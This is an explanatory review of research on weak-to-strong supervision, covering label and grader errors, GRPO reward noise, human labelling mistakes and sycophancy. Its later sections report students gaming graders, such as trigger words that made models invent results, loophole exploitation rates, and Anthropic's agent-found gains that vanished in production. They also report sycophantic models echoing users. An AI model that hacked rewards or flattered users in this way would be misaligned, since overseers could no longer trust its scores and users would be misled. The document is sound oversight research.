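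Fine-tuning whole models gave similarly varied results. In one version, the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts. Prompt length is unrelated to the right answer but easy for a language model to detect, and students learned these errors much faster than a weak model's natural errors. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer, such as "I think this is correct", and asked for the student's opinion. The student could then match its training labels by copying the stated answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students' size and pretraining had not changed, so neither protects a student when the supervisor's errors are easy enough to reproduce. Burns and colleagues consider this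 a warning about future models that may find human errors easy to predict.

Common remedies for noisy labels did little against the natural errors. In preliminary trials, stronger penalties on large weights, dropout, LoRA, and a loss function designed for label noise gave no significant benefit. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when those labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The researchers did not fully tune these methods, but the results would be expected if the errors are mostly systematic, since there would be little random noise for the remedies to correct.

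### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The most successful method on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own current answers:

loss = (1 − *α*) CE(student, weak label) + *α* CE(student, own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and "own answer" means the student's probability rounded to yes or no. This loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two labels, with weight *α* on the student's own answer and 1 − *α* on the supervisor's label. *α* rose from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

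Suppose a supervisor that sorts messages into complaints and praise gives the kettle message an 80% chance of being praise, while the student leans towards "complaint". With *α* = 0.75, the blended label gives "complaint" a probability of

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8

The weak label alone would have given it 0.2. Once *α* reaches 0.5, the blended label for a message never favours the class the student has rejected, however sure the supervisor is. The weak labels can still change the student's answer through their effect on similar messages, but they have most influence at the start, which is also when students in the overfitting experiments were still getting better at the real task.

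With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the ideal moment added only about 5 points to PGR, compared with 15 without the confidence loss. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it had trained on.

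For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also didn't help on some tasks where the gap between the models was small, or where larger models did worse even with true labels. It requires a rough estimate of how common each answer is, because the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes". This makes it hard to use outside tasks with a few fixed answers. When the prompt contained the weak label, average PGR with the confidence loss fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05, with wide variation between tasks.

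The method depends on the student's early answers being better than the supervisor's. If the student had leaned towards "praise" for the kettle message, the loss would have reinforced that error just as strongly.

In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without preference labels. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Adding ideal stopping brought PGR to 30% to 40%. Greater familiarity with the task apparently made the student less likely to learn the supervisor's errors.

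### Replications and newer models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It scored models by how reliably they ranked positive examples above negative ones. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets, and the other four were too easy to show a difference between the models.

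The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain could be due to chance (*p* = 0.135). This is consistent with the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at comparable model sizes. EleutherAI then used the trained student to relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Removing the 10% of examples where a simple classifier on the student's internal features most disagreed with the supervisor didn't consistently help either.

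*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60% of the time could train on labels that are 70% accurate and reach 75% accuracy. A possible explanation is that the two models have complementary knowledge. The supervisor has learned the task from true labels, while the student's pretraining lets it answer some questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The paper examines 12 pairs of models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion.

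If the student ends up giving the same probabilities as its supervisor, it cannot be any better. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a bound:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − *C*√(disagreement)

Here *C* is a constant, and disagreement measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. Charikar and colleagues had shown that disagreement guarantees an improvement under certain conditions, and this bound shows that a large improvement requires disagreement. But ordinary training minimizes disagreement. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues found that better supervisors produced more accurate students, and that the confidence of larger students tended to be less reliable.

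Later studies that vary model size give mixed results. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to train chatbots on preferences. Gains were larger when the supervisor and student were closer in size, and also when the student was larger. Its example of the second trend compares a 3B model teaching a 7B model with a 1.5B model teaching a 3B model. The supervisor is also larger in the first pair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of student size.

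Students can also learn from written reasoning rather than from answers alone. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained students with 7 to 32 billion parameters on reasoning written by models with 0.5 to 14 billion. It reports that supervisors that reasoned in a structured way could improve much stronger students, regardless of the supervisors' size or how often their final answers were right. A student may therefore learn a useful way of reasoning from a supervisor without adopting its wrong conclusions.

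The highest reported PGR comes from AI agents that searched for better training methods. Anthropic first had two researchers spend seven days on four promising existing methods, and they reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat data using Qwen models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 total hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

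However, a server scored the agents' attempts using PGR, which requires true labels to calculate. Each score therefore gave the agents a little information about the true labels, which a supervisor without those labels could not provide. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting to them.

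### Why stopping early can help

Theory helps explain how a student can outperform a supervisor it was only trained to imitate. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and fits the truth as well as a network of its size can. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the supervisor's answers by gradient flow.

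In the best case, the student's squared error is roughly the square of the supervisor's. Suppose the truth lies along a single direction and has squared size 1, and the supervisor's squared error is 0.1. Because the supervisor is a best fit, its answers equal 90% of the truth plus an unrelated leftover of squared size 0.09. The missing 10% of the truth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the leftover contributes 0.09. If the truth's direction is strong and the leftover lies mostly in weak ones, the student can learn the 90% and stop before it learns much of the leftover. Its error is then close to 0.01. It can't remove the remaining 0.01, because it can't tell from the labels that the supervisor has shrunk the truth by 10%.

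If training continues, the student learns the leftover too and ends with exactly the supervisor's error, even if the student is infinitely wide. Choosing when to stop is also harder when the truth has both simple and complex parts, because the best time to stop for one part can be wrong for another. These results hold for formulas that approximate large networks, and Oliveira and Paquette found that simulations matched the formulas closely.

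*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a small convolutional network that learns from a linear one. With abundant data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if trained too long. With scarce data, it fits the labels, and whether this is benign or harmful depends on how many there are.

### How many weak labels a student needs

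A student can also beat its supervisor while fitting every weak label exactly. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove this for two linear classifiers, each using the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The supervisor trains on *n* true labels and is barely better than guessing. The student could represent the supervisor perfectly, including its errors, but it has richer features in which the true pattern stands out more, and it trains on more than *n* of the supervisor's labels.

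The student's accuracy depends on the ratio *s* between the true signal and everything else in its answers:

accuracy = ½ + arctan(*s*)/π

This gives 53% for *s* = 0.1, 75% for *s* = 1, and 97% for *s* = 10. More weak labels can raise *s* because the faint true signal in them adds up, while the supervisor's errors spread over many weak directions. In very large problems, the student goes from guessing to near-perfect accuracy once the number of weak labels passes a threshold.

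A larger student can need fewer weak labels. In one of the paper's settings with *n* = 1,000, the threshold given by the formula is around 4,000 weak labels for a student with 32 million features and around 2,000 for one with 63 million. Adding features beyond 63 million no longer lowers the threshold. These figures ignore constant factors. The larger student's advantage also depends on the model's assumption that the useful features become stronger relative to the rest as the total number of features grows.

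The theorem also holds only up to a maximum number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai introduced this limit for technical reasons, though they believe it is close to necessary. They expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) works out both limits for linear regression. In the first result, the student has exactly the same features as its supervisor and trains without early stopping. With *p* features and at least *p* weak labels, the student recovers the supervisor's weights and copies it perfectly. With fewer labels, it recovers only part of those weights, and on average it keeps more of the strong directions than of the weak ones. This helps if the supervisor's errors are mainly in weak directions, but with too few labels the student also loses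 too much of the true signal.

They simulated a case with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 noisy labels. The student did worse than its supervisor when trained on fewer than about 17 weak labels and better when trained on more, though its advantage shrank to zero as the number of weak labels approached 400. In a noisier case with a different mix of strong and weak directions, the student did better than its supervisor with one or two weak labels, worse with up to about 29, and better again with more.

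Their second model gives the student more random features than the supervisor. In one example, 20 of 400 input dimensions carry the signal and the supervisor has 16 features. Their formulas then predict when the student will win:

| Held fixed | Student beats its supervisor with |
|---|---|
| 320 student features | About 45–143 weak labels, or more than about 650 |
| 200 weak labels | About 25–95 student features, or more than 430 |

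Between these ranges, the number of features is too close to the number of labels. This is the interpolation threshold from double descent, where an exact fit becomes unstable. With 200 weak labels, widening the student from 50 features to 200 would therefore turn a gain into a loss, and widening it further to 1,000 would restore the gain.

The student can filter out its supervisor's errors only if the number of labels or the number of features is limited. If it has more than 400 of both, it copies the supervisor exactly.

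Neither model penalizes large weights, though such penalties can do some of the same filtering. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) includes such a penalty and finds that when a supervisor's error is mostly variance, a student can always achieve an error that shrinks faster with scale than the supervisor's. By contrast, if a company's raters all misread sarcasm, their shared error is bias.

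### More labels in language-model pretraining

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from language models that too many weak labels can erase a student's advantage. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to match another model's probabilities for the next token, a method called distillation. The supervisor is usually larger than the student, but they also tried smaller supervisors. Unlike the students of Burns and colleagues, these students were not pretrained before distillation.

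When the student was larger than its supervisor, it could predict real text better than the supervisor did, but only with a limited amount of training data. As the training data increased from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens across runs, the student's loss fell below the supervisor's, then rose until it matched. Busbridge and colleagues explain the eventual match by saying that a larger student can represent the supervisor's function and will reproduce it given enough examples. They say this does not explain why the student did better with intermediate amounts of data. Zeinalpour and Najafi regard the result as the upper end of their own range of label counts.

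The form of the labels also affects the student's calibration. A student trained on its supervisor's full probabilities was well calibrated, and more training data improved its calibration. When the labels contained only the supervisor's most probable token, the student became overconfident, and more data made this worse. Real text can continue in many ways, so always recording the most likely continuation introduces a systematic error that more data does not average out.

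*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of the supervisor and the student while training each on 50 billion tokens. Distillation from smaller models improved students' results on other kinds of text and on practical tasks. But larger students benefited less on text like their training data, and an 8-billion-parameter student got worse on it with every smaller supervisor. So even with the same models and amount of training, whether a weak supervisor helped a large student depended on what the researchers measured.

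## Errors in the rewards used for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader's mistakes can therefore affect more answers as training continues. In a fixed dataset, by contrast, if 1% of the labels are wrong, that share stays at 1% however long the student trains. Suppose a grader approves every answer that contains a certain stock phrase, and 1% of the student's answers contain it at the start. Each reward makes the phrase more common, so the mistake can affect nearly all of the answers by the end.

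Much recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the student's final answer against an answer key, or runs tests on its code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the student writes a group of answers to each question, often 16, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

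Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

### How random errors weaken the signal

A grader's false positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate (FN) is the share of correct answers it rejects. Assume for now that its errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 1 − FN and wrong answers earn FP. The difference is

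J = 1 − FP − FN

If a share *c* of the answers is correct, the average reward is FP + *c*J. Subtracting this average from each reward, as GRPO does, leaves

correct answers: (1 − FN) − (FP + *c*J) = (1 − *c*)J

wrong answers: FP − (FP + *c*J) = −*c*J

With a perfect grader, the two values would be 1 − *c* and −*c*, so random errors multiply the signal by J. If both error rates equal *p*, J is 1 − 2*p*, the same factor by which random errors shrink the average label in a two-class problem.

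Two graders can make the same number of errors and still have very different values of J. Suppose the student gets 20 out of 100 answers right, and each grader makes 16 errors.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Rejects 16 of 20 correct answers | Accepts 16 of 80 wrong answers |
| FN | 80% | 0% |
| FP | 0% | 20% |
| J | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both graders judge 84% of the answers correctly, but the lenient one gives a signal four times as strong. If the student got 80 answers right instead, and the graders made 16 errors each, the strict grader would have a J of 0.8 and the lenient one a J of 0.2.

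GRPO narrows this difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J/σ. When 20% of answers are correct, the gap is 1.02 for the strict grader, 1.67 for the lenient one and 2.5 for a perfect one. In groups of 16, however, the strict grader would reject every answer about half the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

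In Rad and colleagues' theory, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero whenever J is positive, however noisy the grader is. Noise then affects the "rate, not fate" of learning. When J is zero, the student drifts, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with artificial grading errors, and the switch from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as predicted. The theory requires the student to find a correct answer occasionally, because otherwise there is no correct answer to reinforce.

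The delay can be long. Late in training with a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers is inversely proportional to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as long. If the grader rejects even a few correct answers, the share is inversely proportional only to training time, and the same reduction takes ten times as long.

Real training stops well before that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that in the Python experiment at J = 0.3, the student scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With a perfect grader, the student scored 20.8.

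### How much random error students tolerate

Gupta and Joshi also describe a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It reached 75.9% with no rewards reversed, so the loss was small considering that J is only 0.2 at 40% noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, where J is 0.4 and the errors should only have slowed learning.

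Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on short Python problems with Qwen3 8B. Each time the student attempted a problem, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse the test results for the whole group of answers. The scores are averages over two checks late in training.

| Groups reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| 20% | 88.4% |
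| 30% | 87.0% |
| 40% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 35.5% |

The results at 50% noise varied greatly between runs. The test set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% noise allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one. Errors on individual answers are less simple to describe because they change how the answers in a group rank against one another. At 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best score averaged 86.4% when rewards were reversed for individual answers and 89.1% when they were reversed for whole groups, although Plesner and colleagues ran the individual-answer version only twice.

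### Errors the student can learn to trigger

The derivation of J assumed that a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Many real errors depend on other features that the student can change, such as the answer's format or wording.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add several decimal numbers. They started with a perfect grader and added one kind of error at a time. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as it did without the error. When the grader accepted answers that were slightly off, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off too low.

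The worst results came from graders that accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader. When the student used the more harmful word, it also answered in a different style, making up results instead of calculating them.

A simple example shows why the outcomes differ so much. Suppose 60% of the student's ordinary answers are right and earn a reward. Answers in a second style contain the trigger and always earn a reward, but only 5% of them are right. Training favours the second style, so accuracy falls towards 5%. If 60% of the answers in the second style were right, accuracy would stay near 60%. It would also stop improving once the student had switched to that style, because every answer would then earn the same reward. If the trigger fooled the grader only half the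 time, the 5%-accurate style would earn a reward 52.5% of the time, less often than ordinary answers, so training would not favour it. Egashira and colleagues found that the student failed to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

J does not predict the collapse. If 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger at the start, J is 0.99, and it never becomes negative because this grader accepts every correct answer.

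The overall error rate can also be a poor guide to how much harm errors do. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite the higher error rate. A likely reason is that a student aiming for the middle of the accepted range still reaches the true value when the range is symmetric.

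Real graders make both kinds of error. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collected for MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. The language model's errors are also more dangerous if a student can trigger them. In one study, 94% of a student's outputs became the same stock opening. Adding judges may not help much, because language models' errors are correlated.

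Plesner and colleagues saw a possible case of this when they replaced the Python tests with a language model that predicted whether code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, so the smaller judge's main weakness was accepting incorrect results. Plesner and colleagues trained a student only once with each judge and did not identify what the student had exploited.

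Some systematic errors do little harm because the student can't make them more frequent. In another study in the synthesis, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

When the student can exploit the grader's errors, using a perfect grader at some steps helps, but those steps may have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments, with a perfect grader at every tenth step, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect grader at every second step, and even then the student kept producing the trigger.

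### Is an imperfect grader good enough?

The title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* seems to contradict that of another 2026 paper, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In that paper, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys were all wrong. The model's accuracy was 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than with correct keys, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

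Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from a dataset that earlier researchers built from the model's mistakes. They found that at least 16.4% of these "wrong" answers were right, usually because a problem had several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. This contamination helps explain why earlier studies reported such good results from supposedly worthless keys. It does not explain the results of Plesner and colleagues, who used different data and reversed the test results directly.

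The type of error explains more. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the student saw a problem, so a problem with reversed rewards in one pass would probably have correct ones in the next. A wrong answer key, however, stays wrong in every pass. Because these keys came from the model's own mistakes, the student could match them easily, and it earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones.

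J is 1 when the answer key is correct. With a wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer, so FN is 100%. If 30% of the student's wrong answers match the key, FP is 30% and J is −0.3, so training pushes the student away from the truth on that question.

The same calculation shows that "50% noise" can mean very different things. Reversing half of all rewards at random gives a J of zero on every question. Replacing half the keys with wrong ones leaves J at 1 for half the questions and, in this example, −0.3 for the rest, averaging 0.35. Accordingly, the score in the Python experiment fell by more than 50 points at 50% noise, while Zhu and Kang's models, trained with five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO, lost 3.1 to 7.3 points with half the keys wrong. At 10% noise, the losses were 0.6 and 1.5 points. The two papers' measurements therefore conflict less than their titles do, though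 the tasks and models also differ.

J does not explain every result in these experiments. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as answer keys, accuracy fell well below the untrained model's. The student's answers would rarely match such a key, so J should be close to zero and training should change accuracy little in either direction.

The effect of errors also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and included a penalty for moving away from the student's starting point. Under such a penalty, the student settles where the penalty balances the reward signal. A weaker signal shifts this balance, so longer training would not necessarily recover the lost performance. The runs also omitted clipping, a common limit on how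 much each update can change the student. Adding it back recovered about 6 points in a short test.

Human mistakes in answer keys can be closer to the harmful case. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A method that adjusts rewards for a known error rate did not consistently help, probably because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

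### Fast reward saturation as a sign of memorization

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked for signs that a student is memorizing answers during reinforcement learning. They recorded the step at which the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum, a point they call saturation. The table shows results after training on only eight mathematics problems, with gains up to saturation in percentage points.

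| Student | Steps to saturation | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model mastered its training problems fastest and improved least on new ones. Storage capacity can't explain the difference, since all three models could easily store eight answers. How quickly a model masters its training problems is only a rough guide to how much it improves on new ones, though. The general Qwen model mastered them faster than the mathematical Qwen model but gained slightly more on MATH-500.

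Rahman and colleagues then replaced some answer keys with the student's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most students did about as well as with correct keys. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, while Llama deteriorated once about 50% were wrong. Qwen also deteriorated at about that level on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in pretraining data. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong keys, which suggests that it fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones.

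Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't seem to be the problem. But when another language model checked the reasoning behind correct mathematical answers, Llama's steps supported the final answer less often than Qwen's did.

To test whether pretraining was responsible, Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or only final solutions. With 70% of the keys wrong, fine-tuning on full reasoning without the extra pretraining brought no meaningful gain, and extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions brought a modest one. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on full reasoning worked best and also slowed saturation. The added training therefore enabled a 3-billion-parameter model to learn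 from unreliable rewards without any increase in size.

### Model size and model family

The effects of size are hard to separate from those of pretraining. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which completely random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping, which can reinforce habits a model already has, or to the model's general strength. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards could help Llama too, but only on certain tasks, so what a model can already do may matter more than its family.

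The few comparisons of size within a model family are inconclusive. Plesner and colleagues first found that Qwen3 4B scored higher than Qwen3 8B at 40% noise, 80.4% against 76.9%. Additional runs raised the larger model's average to 81.7% and put it ahead. The five models in Zhu and Kang's database experiment ranged from 32 to 685 billion parameters, and all lost accuracy. They came from several families, so the experiment shows only that a very large model can still lose accuracy when trained on wrong answer keys.

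Studies of reward hacking, in which a student earns rewards by exploiting the grader's mistakes, disagree on whether larger models do it more. In one environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain size, and its rate rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, but even the lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, was 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding models by general ability instead of size. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but even the strongest model had a gap.

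These results are compatible if greater ability has two opposing effects. A more capable student solves more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from a trigger. It is also more likely to come across a trigger that a weaker student would never produce. Which effect is larger would then depend on how hard the task is and how easy the grader's mistakes are to find.

Training can also change how often models of the same size exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The paper does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Training several sizes of model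 from one family, with the same pretraining data and grading errors, would be a clearer test.

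## Errors made by human supervisors

Most supervisors in the preceding experiments were programs, small models or researchers who inserted errors on purpose. People make a different mix of mistakes. The most direct way to measure that mix is to have people label data whose correct labels are known.

### Three raters per photograph

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three different people per image. Judged against the official labels, individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time and the majority vote was wrong 9.0% of the time. If the workers' errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the majority vote would have been wrong only about 6.0% of the time.

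By the same figures, all three raters made the same mistake on about 0.5% of the images, or some 240. At least one label was wrong for 40.2% of the images, so all three were right for 59.8%, but all three agreed on 60.3%. If the raters' errors had been independent, they would have agreed on a wrong label for only three or four images. In some of the 240 cases, the raters may have been right and the official label wrong. But the count also leaves out some images that most people would mislabel, because three raters don't always all make the common mistake. If 60% of people would choose the same wrong label for an image, three raters would all choose it only 22% of the time, so 240 unanimous errors could come from about 1,100 such images, or 2% of the dataset.

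Raters did worse with 100 possible labels. One person labelled each image, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so a student that treated all photographs of pine trees alike would learn the wrong name for them. Not every disagreement with the official labels is a clear mistake. When a photograph showed a man holding up a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but raters tended to answer "man".

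Wei and colleagues tested whether errors depended on the image by dividing each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar photographs. The rates at which raters confused the classes differed between groups by far more than chance would explain. The researchers then made artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but placed the errors on random images within each class. The table shows how accurate a ResNet-34 was after ordinary training on each kind of label.

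| Training labels | Share wrong | With human errors | With artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority of three raters | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One rater | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any rater gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With one rater per image, human errors lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and artificial ones by 1.9. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from which images the raters got wrong. Wei and colleagues also found that the network memorized human errors more easily, which they attribute to raters erring on ambiguous or misleading images. But with 100 classes, human errors lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than artificial ones, so the effect of human errors being predictable varies between tasks.

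### Mistakes shared by training and test labels

Test labels also come from people, so a student that repeats their mistakes can look better than it is. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. A trained model flagged labels that contradicted its predictions. Five people checked each flagged label the researchers selected for review, and about half of these turned out to be wrong.

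This search is likely to miss errors like the raters' misreading of sarcasm. A model that has learned to label sarcastic complaints as praise agrees with the wrong labels, so it doesn't flag them. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed a sample of images that the model had not flagged, spending 67 seconds on each label, compared with about 5 seconds for the ordinary raters. They found label problems in 16% of these images, which raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. More than half of these extra problems were images with more than one valid label.

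Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 pretrained ImageNet models on the images whose wrong labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The same reversal appeared among 13 CIFAR-10 models. On the full test sets, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged, because these images were a small minority. But ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if their share rose from about 3% to 9%.

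Part of this apparent evidence that larger models repeat more human errors may come from how the researchers chose the images. For ImageNet, a ResNet-50 flagged suspicious labels, and an image entered the comparison when people preferred the ResNet-50's answer to the official label. This gave similar models an advantage on the corrected labels, where ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the top two places. Northcutt and colleagues also mention that developers may have tuned the larger models to flawed test labels. They did not separate these effects from large networks' ability to learn patterns of labelling error.

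The result still contrasts with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer of a weak model's mistakes. Their students had extensive pretraining and only brief fine-tuning, whereas the ImageNet models had learned from more than a million human labels, which gave them much more opportunity to learn how people err.

### Flattery and common falsehoods

Raters can make more kinds of mistakes when judging a chatbot's answers than when naming the object in a photograph. They may prefer an answer because it is long, sounds confident or agrees with them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. People sometimes made the systematic error of preferring a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to a correct one.

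A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to match the user's opinions. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's stated view. Human ratings cannot be the only cause, because the pattern also appeared in models that had only been pretrained. A model that predicts text well may have learned that people often talk to others who share their opinions.

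Lin, Hilton and Evans found a similar pattern with common misconceptions. Their 2021 test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The supervisors were in effect everyone who had written the training text, and larger models imitated their falsehoods better.

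Later training weakened this link between size and falsehood. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback and much better afterwards. Raters who can check an answer may reject a misconception that is common on the internet, so their feedback can correct errors the model learned from other people.

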